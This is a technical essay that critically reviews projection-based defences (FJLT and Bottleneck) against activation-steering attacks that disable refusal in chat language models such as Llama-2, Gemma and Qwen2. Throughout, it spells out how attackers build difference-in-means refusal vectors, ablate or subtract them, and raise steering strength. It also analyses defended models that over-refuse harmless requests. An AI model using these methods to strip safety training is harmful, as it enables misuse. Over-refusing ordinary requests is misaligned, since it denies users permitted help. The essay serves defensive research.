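| (−1, −2) | Harmless | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The harmful average is (0, 1) and the harmless one is (0, −1), so r = (0, 2) and ablation sets the second coordinate to zero. The squared changes are 4, 0, 0 and 4, with an average of 2. In these data, the second coordinate is always the first plus 1 for a harmful prompt and the first minus 1 for a harmless one. The first coordinate is therefore a good guess at what the second would be without the label, and LEACE sets the second to that value. Each squared change is then 1. Under either method every harmful point lands on a harmless one, so erasing the linear part of the concept erases all of it here. Whether this happens depends on the data. LEACE would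 not change the four points of the earlier example, because r is already zero there.

Experiments with LEACE show that such a deletion can be precise, but that it can also do serious damage when the model relies on the deleted information. On short biographies processed by BERT, erasing gender left linear classifiers no better than chance at predicting it, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Belrose and colleagues then erased part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models, working from the first layer to the last because each edit changes what later layers receive. The prediction loss of LLaMA-7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, but stayed at 0.69 when they deleted the same number of random directions. Which dimensions were deleted mattered far more than how many, as one would expect from the attack on refusal,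 where deleting a single dimension is enough to disable it.

### The price of complete erasure

LEACE leaves nonlinear information behind, and one might ask for an eraser that leaves none. Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues worked out what this must cost, in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025). Let X be the original vector, X′ the erased one and C the concept. Erasure is perfect if the mutual information I(X′; C), the number of bits that X′ reveals about C, is zero. In that case

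I(X′; X) ≤ H(X | C)

where H(X | C) is the uncertainty about X that remains once C is known. The erased vector can keep at most the information about the original that has nothing to do with the concept.

If the four points are equally likely, identifying one takes 2 bits. Someone who already knows whether the prompt is harmful has two candidates left and needs only 1 bit, so a perfect eraser can keep at most 1 bit. Dropping x₂ keeps that 1 bit. The remaining coordinate is 1 or −1 equally often for harmful and harmless prompts, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Dropping x₂ is also the guessed ablation from before, which stops the model from refusing.

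Chowdhury and colleagues assume a finite set of vectors, each belonging to only one group. They argue that an eraser can reach the limit only if every group has the same number of vectors and the same set of probabilities across them. Otherwise perfect erasure is still possible but loses more of the other information. In tests on artificial three-dimensional data, iterative null-space projection and LEACE kept much of the other information but leaked the concept. Two earlier nonlinear methods removed the concept but also much of the rest. Chowdhury and colleagues' own method removed the concept completely, and reached the limit when the groups met the condition.

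Teo and colleagues cite this result as setting realistic expectations for any erasure technique. Their own defence has a more basic difficulty. A fairness researcher wants to erase information about whether a job applicant is a man or a woman, but refusal depends on information about whether a prompt is harmful.

### Where the comparison with defence breaks down

Teo and colleagues class steering attackers as linear concept erasers. This fits directional ablation exactly, because ablation removes information. It fits activation addition, which they also include, less well, because subtracting r from every activation removes no information. The subtraction shifts the averages of harmful and harmless prompts equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged, so a linear classifier trained on the shifted activations separates the two groups as well as before. The attack works by moving harmful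 prompts to where harmless ones used to be, so that later layers process them as harmless. Both attacks fail if r is zero.

Concept erasure also guarantees only a limit on what a classifier can learn from the activations, not on how the rest of the model responds when a steering attacker changes them. In the four-point example, neither coordinate on its own has any gap in averages, yet subtracting 2 from the second coordinate of (1, 1) changes the model's answer.

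The guarantee also covers only the activations that were projected, not what later layers compute from them. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022), warn that an erased concept can leak through a classifier trained on the erased vectors, and a transformer runs dozens of further computations on each activation. Suppose the small network from the four-point example writes its score into the residual stream as a third coordinate. The next layer then receives (1, 1, 2) and (−1, −1, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, −1, −2) and (−1, 1, −2) for harmless ones. The difference in means is now (0, 0, 4), which the attacker can use as a steering vector.

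In any model that refuses in the usual way, the average vectors for harmful and harmless prompts must eventually separate. The model's last step computes the raw score of every next token as a linear function of the final vector. If the two averages still coincided there, each token would have the same average score in both groups, which is hard to reconcile with a model that opens nearly all its refusals with "I cannot" and hardly ever opens other answers that way. A defence can therefore at best keep the distinction nonlinear in the layers where an edit would help the attacker most.

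The largest difference is in what each side wants from retraining. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the biographies, then measured how much more often a profession classifier recognised the right profession for one gender than for the other. Erasure reduced the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased vectors raised accuracy slightly, to 78.1%, but widened the gap again to 0.158. This is a setback for fairness, but a designer who has projected away part of a safety signal hopes retraining will restore refusal in the same way.

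Belrose and colleagues wondered whether, if a concept were erased throughout training, the optimiser would "circumvent" the constraint by encoding the concept nonlinearly. They would count that as a failure, but a projection defence needs it to happen. However, training is unlikely to find a nonlinear code if the projection leaves some linear gap, because widening that gap is probably an easier way to restore refusal. Teo and colleagues report that safety loses its linear separability in their defended models, "suggesting a potential non-linear encoding", but lost separability is weaker evidence than equal averages. Two overlapping clouds of points can have different centres even when no flat boundary separates them, and the attacker needs only the centres.

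## Does a smaller dimension make steering harder?

Teo and colleagues have a more general reason for expecting a projection to help, one that does not depend on which directions it discards. They think that large activation spaces are what makes steering possible in the first place. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A model represents abstract concepts, such as emotion or safety, as linear directions only if its activation space is large enough.
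2. Steering attacks exploit those directions, so a larger model is also a more vulnerable one.
3. The capacity of linear classifiers, meaning how flexibly they can fit different labels, grows with the dimension of their input.
4. In a smaller space a linear classifier should therefore do worse at picking out the concept, and an attacker should have more trouble finding a good steering vector.

They call the conflict between ability and vulnerability the paradox of linear separability. Scaling a model up improves it but, by the same means, exposes its safety training to attack. Their evidence about abstract concepts comes from experiments on emotion, and their claim about capacity comes from a theorem in learning theory.

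### Emotion in small and large models

Teo and colleagues tested emotion instead of safety because some of the small models they wanted to compare have no safety-trained version. Each prompt described a pleasant situation, such as a message from a crush, or an unpleasant one, such as a friend who doesn't show up. They ran the prompts through Qwen 0.5B, GPT-XL, Qwen 7B and Llama-2-7B, then plotted the activations along their first two principal components.

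In the third layer, the two kinds of prompt were well mixed in every model. In the last layer, they formed separate clusters in the two models with more than 3,000 dimensions but still overlapped in the smaller two. The researchers then trained linear probes on last-layer activations from a wider range of models and tested them on emotions left out of the training set. The probes were clearly more accurate in models with more than about 2,000 dimensions.

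However, these models differ in more than dimension. Qwen 7B has fourteen times as many parameters as Qwen 0.5B, and GPT-XL and Llama-2-7B come from different developers, who trained them on different data. A small model may also process the prompts less accurately. Isolating the effect of dimension would require training models that differ only in width, which nobody in this debate seems to have done.

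The plots suggest that having many dimensions is not enough to separate the emotions. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 dimensions in both its third and last layers, yet only the last layer separates the emotions. The computation between those layers must have produced the separation.

A plot of two components can also hide a boundary. Teo and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts overlapped in a two-component plot for Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, a chat model with 3,072 dimensions, but a flat boundary separated them once they added a third component. The emotion clusters in the small models might also separate with more components, although the probe results make this less likely. A large space seems unnecessary for less abstract distinctions. Saglam and colleagues found that flat boundaries separated most pairs of scientific fields in a set of models with as few as 768 dimensions.

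Results for emotion may also not apply to safety behaviours such as refusal. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) describes earlier findings that a steering vector's effect varies widely between behaviours and is sometimes the opposite of what was intended. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, which could give a small model a clear refusal direction even if it has no clear direction for emotion.

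### The capacity of linear classifiers

The theoretical part of the argument uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels. Take N activations x₁, …, x_N and label each one by a coin toss, σᵢ = +1 or −1. For each set of tosses, choose the function f in the family F whose outputs agree best with the labels, and then average the agreement over all possible tosses:

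R(F) = E_σ [ max over f in F of (1/N) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

For almost any data, a high-scoring family of functions contains one that fits. The family here is the set of linear functions f(x) = w·x whose weight vector w has length at most L.

The bound takes only a few steps. The sum Σ σᵢ (w·xᵢ) equals w·(Σ σᵢ xᵢ), and the best w of length L points along Σ σᵢ xᵢ. The complexity is therefore L/N times the average length of Σ σᵢ xᵢ. An average length is at most the square root of the average squared length. In the average squared length, every cross term σᵢσⱼ xᵢ·xⱼ cancels, because the two coins agree as often as they disagree, and what remains is the sum of the squared lengths of the activations:

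R(F) ≤ (L/N) √(‖x₁‖² + … + ‖x_N‖²)

An example with two activations shows what the bound measures. If they are (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are perpendicular, every pair of labels has a w that fits it. With L = 1, the complexity is then √50/2, or about 3.5, which exactly equals the bound. If both activations are (3, 4), no function can give them different labels, so the complexity falls to 2.5, but the bound is still about 3.5.

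To bring in the dimension, Teo and colleagues assume that every coordinate of an activation is an independent Gaussian number with variance 1. The squared length of an activation is then D on average, the sum of all N is ND, and the expected complexity satisfies

R(F) ≤ L √(D/N)

With 200 prompts and L = 1, the bound is about 4.5 for D = 4,096 and 3.2 for D = 2,048. Halving the dimension divides the bound by √2, or about 1.41.

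### From capacity to steering

The mathematics is correct, but it does not support the conclusion that a good steering vector becomes harder to find. Doubling N, the number of prompts, lowers the bound by the same factor of 1.41 as halving D. If a lower bound meant a harder search, attackers would make their task harder by collecting more prompts.

In practice, using more prompts produces better steering vectors. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, computed steering vectors for Llama 3 models from one to several hundred examples. Vectors from more examples were more reliable and did less damage to the models' other abilities, but there was little further gain beyond about 80 to 100 examples, which an attacker can write in an afternoon.

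Low capacity normally improves generalisation. In the standard bound, a classifier's error on new examples exceeds its training error by at most a term proportional to the Rademacher complexity, plus a term that shrinks as the number of training examples grows. A smaller complexity should therefore help an attacker who wants a vector that works on unseen prompts, provided the two groups remain as far apart as before.

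The bound does not determine whether harmful and harmless prompts remain apart, because it limits how well linear functions can fit random labels, and these labels are not random. A linear classifier has very little capacity in one dimension, yet in the toy model of the first section, a threshold on the component along r̂ classifies all four prompts correctly.

Halving D to 2,048 also doesn't prevent a linear classifier from fitting random labels to a typical set of 200 prompts, because there are still far more dimensions than prompts.

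In addition, the dimension appears in the bound only because of the assumption of unit variance. Without that assumption, the bound depends on the lengths of the activations, not on their number of coordinates. A random projection with the usual rescaling approximately preserves those lengths, so the bound stays roughly the same.

A further difficulty is that the standard attack trains no classifier. The accuracy of a difference-in-means vector depends on how widely the activations scatter around the two averages. The relevant quantity is a signal-to-noise ratio,

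SNR = ‖r‖² / (total variance of the harmful group + total variance of the harmless group)

where the total variance is the sum of the variances of all coordinates. With n independent prompts in each group, the expected squared error of the estimated vector, as a fraction of ‖r‖², is 1/(n × SNR). For an SNR of 0.1 and 100 prompts per group, this comes to 0.1, and the estimate has a cosine of about 0.95 with the true vector.

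A random projection shrinks the squared gap and the variances by the same factor on average, so their ratio hardly changes. If the discarded dimensions contain mostly noise, the ratio rises and the attacker gets a less noisy vector.

The claim that good vectors become hard to find also assumes that they are scarce. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that a single direction is enough to control refusals that come from safety training, and that several distinct directions give comparable control, so an attacker who misses one can use another.

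### Separating groups and steering the model

The argument also assumes that groups that are easier to separate are easier to steer, and the evidence for this is mixed. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested it on six instruction-tuned Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 38 multiple-choice datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. They defined steerability as how fast a model's preference for the target answer rises with steering strength. Across datasets and layers, the correlation between steerability and the signal-to-noise ratio just defined was 0.76, and it was 0.74 after controlling for either dataset or layer.

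This supports the link between separation and steering that Teo and colleagues need, but lends no support to a link with dimension. Bhattarai and Alhanai also measured the intrinsic dimension of the differences between paired activations, and it predicted steerability poorly, with a correlation of 0.07 after they controlled for the layer. (Intrinsic dimension is a property of the data, and a model with a large hidden dimension can have a low one.)

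They then built artificial activations from overlapping feature directions, so that the true direction was known. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the difference in means recovered that direction. The ratio had essentially no relation to the largest overlap between features, which one would expect to grow if a model had to fit the same concepts into fewer dimensions.

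*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. Across 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and impersonations of public figures, measures of how well a vector separated the groups did not predict whether steering succeeded. The two studies covered different behaviours, which may explain some of the disagreement. Bhattarai and Alhanai also stress that their result is a correlation, and that a third factor might cause both separation and steerability.

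A steering vector taken from a classifier (a probe) can behave quite differently from one computed as a difference in means, even when both give a usable direction. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) found that in two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2-2B-it, probe vectors needed a strength setting about 20 times that of difference-in-means vectors for a comparable effect. Some of that gap may come from how the vectors were scaled. Still, a drop in probe accuracy after a projection is an unreliable guide to how well an attacker can steer the model with a difference-in-means vector.

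### A small model under attack

The most direct evidence against the paradox comes from an appendix to the paper that proposed it. Teo and colleagues attacked Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, which has 896 dimensions, well below the 2,000 at which their emotion probes improved. They note that this model separates harmful and harmless prompts less clearly than larger models such as Llama-2-7B do. By their argument, the model should be hard to steer.

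The smaller undefended model was not resistant to steering. Under activation addition, it gave a stock refusal phrase on 1% of harmful requests. The table compares it with its defended versions, a control that received the same kind of fine-tuning but no projection, and the undefended 7B model of the same family, which has 3,584 dimensions. The safety score is the share of answers to harmful requests that a separate classifier judged safe.

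| Model, after activation addition | Refusal score, harmful requests | Safety score, harmful requests | Refusal score, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B, no defence | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2-0.5B, fine-tuned control | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2-0.5B, FJLT | 0.54 ± 0.22 | 0.71 ± 0.18 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2-0.5B, Bottleneck | 0.11 ± 0.07 | 0.32 ± 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2-7B, no defence | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.91 |

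Teo and colleagues give no scores for the small model before the attack, so part of its low refusal score may reflect weak safety training. Weak training can't explain the last column, where adding the vector made the small model refuse 91% of harmless requests, the same share as in the 7B model. Within this model family, a fourfold difference in dimension had no visible effect on how well the attacker could induce refusals. The small model's slightly higher safety score may only mean that its answers were too poor to count as harmful.

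The paper treats the defended versions as a sign that its methods help even where the linear structure is weak. But the Bottleneck model refused fewer harmful requests than the fine-tuned control. The FJLT model did much better than the control, but its listed target dimension is K = 96, and an attention head in Qwen2-0.5B has only 896 / 14 = 64 dimensions. Unless the figure is a misprint, this projection did not reduce the dimension, so its benefit must have another cause.

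### Steerability against model size

If the paradox held, larger models should generally be easier to steer. Most studies from 2025 and 2026 either suggest that they are harder to steer or find no trend.

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, tested refusal itself, on the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their hidden dimensions are 4,096, 5,120 and 8,192. The models chose between a refusing and a complying answer while the researchers added or subtracted a difference-in-means vector at one layer at a time. Steering grew less effective with size, and they summarised the peak effect y for a model with x billion parameters as

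y = 0.081 + 2.4 e^(−0.42x)

which gives about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08 for the three models. A curve with three adjustable constants can pass through almost any three points, so the formula itself means little, but the decline is the reverse of what the paradox predicts. At every size, steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it.

Ali and colleagues suggest that the additional computation in a larger model outweighs the edit. Results from Llama 3 suggest instead that a larger model needs stronger steering. When Hao and colleagues steered the 8B and 70B models on traits such as honesty and power-seeking, both reached the same peak effect, but the 70B model needed a higher strength. Steering raised the target behaviour at strengths up to about 2 in the 8B model and about 6 in the 70B model, and beyond that the effect reversed. A test at one fixed strength would therefore make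 the larger model look resistant, even though an attacker could turn the strength up.

The 70B model also stayed coherent under stronger steering. But at the same steering strength, it did worse than the 8B model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, so large models may not tolerate steering better in every respect.

There is also some evidence that a large model can actively recover from steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models off topic, for example towards body positions when the question was about probability. Llama-3.3-70B explicitly corrected itself and improved its answer in 3.8% of cases, while the four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%. The 70B model's figure rose to 14.8% when the prompt told it to get back on track if it noticed itself drifting. McKenzie and colleagues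 can't tell whether size, architecture or training explains the difference between the models, and they didn't steer refusal.

None of these studies isolates the hidden dimension, so they do not show that a wider model is safer. Differences between individual models may well be larger than any effect of width. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and found that many models showed no improvement. With that much variation, a comparison of a few models of different sizes is weak evidence for a general law in either direction.

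### A reply based on retraining

Teo and colleagues' best reply is probably to drop the argument from capacity and argue from retraining instead. A chat model that learned to refuse in 4,096 dimensions has arranged its concepts to suit that space. If a projection removes half of those dimensions, retraining has to rearrange the concepts, and there may no longer be room for every concept to have its own direction. Some might then become nonlinear, as they suggest. Qwen2-0.5B would not be a counterexample, because it had 896 dimensions from the start of training and could develop a refusal direction within them.

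This reply is consistent with the results on the 7B models, where most of the defended versions resist steering much better than the fine-tuned controls. But accepting it means giving up the paradox, because if small models trained from scratch have usable refusal directions, then the protection comes from disrupting a trained model, and scaling up is not what made it vulnerable. The reply also needs an explanation of why a model with 2,048 dimensions would lack room, given how many nearly perpendicular directions fit in that space, and why retraining would not rebuild a linear signal.

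Inserting a new layer into a trained model, or scrambling the queries and keys of one attention head, disturbs the model whether or not the dimension falls. To test whether the dimension itself matters, one could train the same Bottleneck model at several values of K, including K = D, where the inserted layer need not compress anything. If the dimension matters, resistance to steering should increase as K falls. Teo and colleagues varied the attention head, the position of the inserted layer and the weight of one term in the loss, but they report no comparison in which only K changes. The experiment should take fairly little compute, since each of their fine-tuning runs took between 4 and 30 minutes on four GPUs.

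## Two projection defences and how well they resist steering

Teo and colleagues built two defended models. They made each by adding a projection to a chat model that already refuses harmful requests, then retraining the model with the projection in place. The FJLT model uses a random matrix to shorten the queries and keys of one attention head. The Bottleneck model sends the residual stream through a narrower layer with trainable weights.

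### The FJLT model

In every layer of Llama-2-7B, the attention head with index 0 computes a query q and a key k of 128 numbers for each token. The defence draws a random matrix Φ for each layer, using the fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss transform, and shortens both vectors to K = 64 numbers. The score for how much one token draws on another becomes

score = (Φq) · (Φk) / √128

Softmax turns the scores into weights as before, and the head applies them to values that still have 128 numbers. (The formula in the paper's appendix divides by √4,096 for this head. Taken literally, that would make the scores about 5.7 times smaller and spread the head's attention more evenly, but it may only be a notation error.) The method is the same for Gemma-1.1-7B, with K = 96. In Qwen2-7B, K is 64 and only the last 8 of the 28 layers have a projected head.

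The researchers then fine-tune the model on 256 harmful prompts from a red-teaming collection, each paired with a refusal generated by Llama-2-7B-Chat. The set contains no harmless prompts. They train Llama-2 for 25 epochs, and Gemma-1.1 and Qwen2 for five.

The training objective comes from work by Qi and colleagues in 2024 on safety training that reaches beyond the first few tokens of an answer. For token t of a refusal, let ρ be the probability that the retrained model gives the token, divided by the probability that the original chat model gives it. The loss adds up, over all tokens,

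(2/β) log(1 + ρ^(−β))

where β is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes every token of the refusal towards a higher probability. Differentiating this loss gives the same push multiplied by 2 / (1 + ρ^β), so the weight on a token depends on how far the retrained model has moved from the original.

| Token of the refusal | β | Weight if its probability has halved | Weight if unchanged | Weight if its probability has doubled |
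|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1.17 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Second to fifth | 2 | 1.60 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Later | 0.1 | 1.03 | 1 | 0.97 |

Training therefore has the strongest effect on early tokens that the projection has made less likely, and a weaker effect once they become more likely than in the original model. Teo and colleagues chose this objective to keep the FJLT model's predictions close to those of the original. But the objective compares the two models only on refusals of harmful prompts, so it does not directly stop the retrained model from refusing harmless ones.

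### The Bottleneck model

The Bottleneck model has one new layer, inserted after the first of the original layers. It replaces each token's activation x with

x′ = g(W_up W_down x)

W_down and W_up are the compressing and expanding matrices of a linear autoencoder, but the paper also includes an unspecified activation function g. If g is nonlinear, K numbers still determine the output, but the outputs need not lie in a K-dimensional subspace. For example, suppose K is 1, W_up turns a number c into (c, −c), and g replaces negative numbers with zero. Then c = 2 gives (2, 0) and c = −2 gives (0, 2), which point in perpendicular directions.

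The training data contain the same harmful prompts and refusals, together with harmless prompts from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions. The answers to the harmless prompts come from the chat model that the researchers are defending. The loss is ordinary fine-tuning on both sets:

loss = −log π(refusal | harmful prompt) − α log π(answer | harmless prompt)

averaged over the examples, where π is the probability the model gives to the whole text. The weight α is 1 for Llama-2 and Qwen2 and 0.1 for Gemma-1.1. Gemma tended to learn to answer everything, harmful requests included, so the researchers raised its number of refusal examples to 586.

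The paper gives two values of K for each Bottleneck model. In the main results table, K is half the hidden dimension, which is 2,048 for Llama-2, 1,536 for Gemma-1.1 and 1,792 for Qwen2. In a table of training settings, K is 64, 96 and 64. These smaller values match the target dimensions of the three FJLT models, so they are probably a copying error. Follow-up experiments on Llama-2 also use 2,048, which the text describes as half the dimension. The difference matters because a layer with K = 64 in Llama-2 would have to pass on everything the model needs about a token using one sixty-fourth of the original dimensions.

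### What the reduction itself can contribute

Both steering attacks edit the residual stream, and neither defence shortens the stream at the layers where an attacker would normally edit it.

| | FJLT model of Llama-2-7B | Bottleneck model of Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| What gets shorter | Queries and keys of one head in each of the 32 layers | The residual stream, once, after the first layer |
| Reduction | 128 to 64 | 4,096 to 2,048 |
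| Dimensions available to the residual stream in later layers | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Harmless prompts in the training data | None | Alpaca prompts with the model's own answers |

The FJLT model of Llama-2 projects queries and keys onto fewer dimensions in one attention head per layer, or 32 of 1,024 heads. Queries and keys determine only how much a head takes from each token, not what it writes into the residual stream. When an attacker subtracts r from an activation, the other 31 heads in each layer, the MLP and the projected head's own values still use all the dimensions of the edited activation. To the extent that Φ preserves inner products, the projected head also responds to the edit much as it would without projection. Preserving inner products should therefore protect the model's ordinary behaviour, but it should also let the steering vector through.

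In Qwen2, the projection comes after the first 20 layers, so it can't directly affect them. If the attacker takes the steering vector from one of those layers, any change in the vector must come from fine-tuning. The paper does not report which layers the attack selected.

The Bottleneck acts on the residual stream at only one place. Each of the 31 later layers can write into all 4,096 dimensions, so the activations can fill the whole space again. An edit made after the inserted layer never passes through it. The inserted layer also comes very early, right after the model's first layer. In the emotion experiments of Teo and colleagues, pleasant and unpleasant prompts were still mixed together in the third layer, so the projection probably acts before the model has computed whether a request is harmful. It can hardly delete a refusal direction that the model computes later.

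If the defences work, then, they probably work by changing what the rest of the model learns during fine-tuning.

### Results against activation addition

The main test uses 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Teo and colleagues appear to compute a new steering vector for each defended model and then subtract it at one layer. The table gives the share of answers that contain a stock refusal phrase. Figures for the controls and defended models are averages over five runs, with the spread between runs after the ± sign. Each design has its own fine-tuned control because the two designs use different training settings.

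| Design | Model | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, attacked | Fine-tuned control, attacked | Defended, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FJLT | Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.66 ± 0.17 | 0.94 ± 0.06 |
| FJLT | Gemma-1.1-7B | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.37 ± 0.23 | 0.90 ± 0.04 |
| FJLT | Qwen2-7B | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.14 ± 0.04 | 0.89 ± 0.09 |
| Bottleneck | Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.55 ± 0.02 | 0.95 ± 0.02 |
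| Bottleneck | Gemma-1.1-7B | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.82 ± 0.08 |
| Bottleneck | Qwen2-7B | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.08 ± 0.00 | 0.23 ± 0.10 |

In five of the six cases, the defended model refuses at least 82% of harmful requests under attack. With 100 prompts, chance would move a refusal rate near 90% by about 3 percentage points, and the defended models beat their controls by far more than that.

Fine-tuning alone accounts for much of the improvement on Llama-2. It raises the refusal rate from 0.03 to 0.66 in one control and 0.55 in the other, which is more than half of the defended models' gain. It does not help against this attack on Gemma-1.1 or Qwen2. The refusal rate of the Gemma control for the Bottleneck falls to zero, so the defended model's rate is 0.82 higher than its control's and 0.41 higher than the undefended model's.

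The Bottleneck largely fails on Qwen2, where the attack still removes most refusals. A separate classifier judged 51% of that model's answers safe, against 19% for its control, so the defence had more effect than the count of refusal phrases suggests. The pattern is the same on AdvBench and HarmBench, two other sets of harmful requests. Under attack, the FJLT models refuse between 79% and 98% of these requests, while the Qwen2 Bottleneck refuses 21% on AdvBench and 8% on HarmBench.

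### Results against directional ablation

A retrained model might resist activation addition only because its difference-in-means vector has become shorter, so subtracting it changes the activations less. An attacker could compensate by multiplying the vector by a larger number. Directional ablation tests whether the shorter vector explains the resistance, because its effect does not depend on the vector's length. The table gives refusal scores on harmful requests after ablation.

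| Model | Version | JailbreakBench | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Undefended | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| | Fine-tuned control | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| | FJLT | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| | Bottleneck | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | Undefended | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| | Fine-tuned control | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| | FJLT | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| | Bottleneck | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
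| Qwen2-7B | Undefended | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| | Fine-tuned control | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| | FJLT | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| | Bottleneck | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.43 |

The FJLT models resist ablation even better than activation addition, so a shorter vector can't be the whole explanation. The Llama-2 Bottleneck does equally well. However, the paper's only control for ablation used the FJLT training settings, not the Bottleneck's. The Qwen2 Bottleneck does better than this control on two benchmarks and slightly worse on HarmBench.

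On AdvBench, 73% of the Gemma Bottleneck's answers contain a refusal phrase, but the classifier labels only 24% safe. If both numbers are right, at least 49% of the answers contain a refusal phrase but are still unsafe, perhaps because the model apologised and then complied. A misprint seems as likely, since the two scores are close on the other benchmarks.

### Steering harmless requests towards refusal

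Activation addition can also make a model refuse harmless requests, and a model with no usable refusal direction should resist this as well. Teo and colleagues tested this on 100 Alpaca prompts. Each cell gives the share of prompts refused before and after they added the vector.

| Version | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-1.1-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.00 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.62 | 0.01 → 0.91 |
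| Fine-tuned control (FJLT settings) | 0.04 → 0.91 | 0.03 → 0.87 | 0.09 → 0.91 |
| FJLT | 0.28 → 0.63 | 0.25 → 0.55 | 0.12 → 0.76 |
| Bottleneck | 0.00 → 0.30 | 0.07 → 0.41 | 0.03 → 0.74 |

The vector still raises the refusal rate by 30 to 71 percentage points in every defended model, so the harmful and harmless averages still differ. However, the same vector barely reduces refusals of harmful requests in most of these models.

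One possible explanation is that retraining has made the models more likely to refuse requests in general. A model that refuses too readily will score well on any test with harmful prompts, including one in which an attacker tries to suppress its refusals. Without any attack, the FJLT models based on Llama-2 and Gemma-1.1 refuse about a quarter of harmless requests, whereas the original models refuse none. It is hard to accept Teo and colleagues' description of these rates as comparable with the original models' when refusals rise from 0 to 28 in 100.

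The FJLT training data may encourage the models to refuse harmless requests. Liu, Zhou and colleagues report in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* that fine-tuning on repetitive pairs of unsafe prompts and standard refusals often has this effect. They found that such data vary much less than general instructions, with about 0.048 of two-word sequences being distinct, compared with 0.205 in the instructions. The FJLT models train only on harmful prompts paired with refusals. However, the controls train on the same 256 examples and refuse only 3–9% of harmless requests, so the data alone do not explain the refusals. The projection must contribute, perhaps by making it harder for the model to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

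A lean towards refusal can't explain everything, though. It should make refusals easier to induce, but adding the vector to harmless requests produces fewer refusals in the defended Llama-2 models than in the undefended one. The starting refusal rates also matter. In the FJLT version of Llama-2, subtracting the vector lowers refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 94%, while adding it raises refusals of harmless ones from 28% to 63%. These changes of 4 and 35 percentage points are much closer in size when measured as odds. Subtracting the vector divides the odds of refusal by about 3 (from 98:2 to 94:6), and adding it multiplies them by about 4 (from 28:72 to 63:37). In undefended Llama-2, subtracting the vector divides the odds by about 1,000. These ratios are rough, because the odds at 98% depend on only two answers out of 100. But they suggest that the vector has lost most of its strength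 in both directions in the FJLT model, and that much of the apparent asymmetry comes from the different starting rates.

The FJLT version of Qwen2 is a more doubtful case. Adding the vector still multiplies the odds of refusing a harmless request by about 23, so the attacker clearly has a strong refusal direction. Yet the model still refuses 89% of harmful requests when the attacker subtracts the vector. The model must either have a second way of producing refusals or refuse harmful prompts by too wide a margin for the vector to overcome.

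The Llama-2 Bottleneck is the best evidence of a real change in how a model refuses. Without an attack, it refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones, so it shows no bias towards refusing or complying. Under attack, it still refuses 95% of harmful requests, and it refuses only 30% of harmless ones when the attacker steers towards refusal.

Even this model might be biased towards refusal in a less visible way, by refusing whenever its activations look unusual. It would answer ordinary harmless prompts, but subtracting r from a harmful prompt might not make its activations resemble a harmless prompt's closely enough to avoid a refusal. Two measurements would help to test this. The first is to add random vectors of the same length as r to the activations of harmless prompts. If they induce as many refusals as r does, the model is reacting to the disturbance and not to a particular direction.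 The second is to record how the model answers harmless prompts after directional ablation, since the published ablation results cover only harmful ones. In the toy model of four prompts, ablation gives every prompt the same component along r̂. A model that refused every prompt in that state, including harmless ones, would be useless but would still pass the published test perfectly.

### Controls that would isolate the dimension

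The fine-tuned controls rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that any extra safety training gives the same protection. They don't show that the protection comes from having fewer dimensions, because each defended model differs from its control in several other ways.

The Bottleneck adds about 16.8 million weights to Llama-2 (two matrices of 4,096 × 2,048) and possibly a nonlinear function. The paper does not report the full-rank control suggested earlier, an inserted layer with K = 4,096, which would also add trainable weights. If that layer resisted steering as well as the one with K = 2,048, the reduction in dimensions would not explain the resistance.

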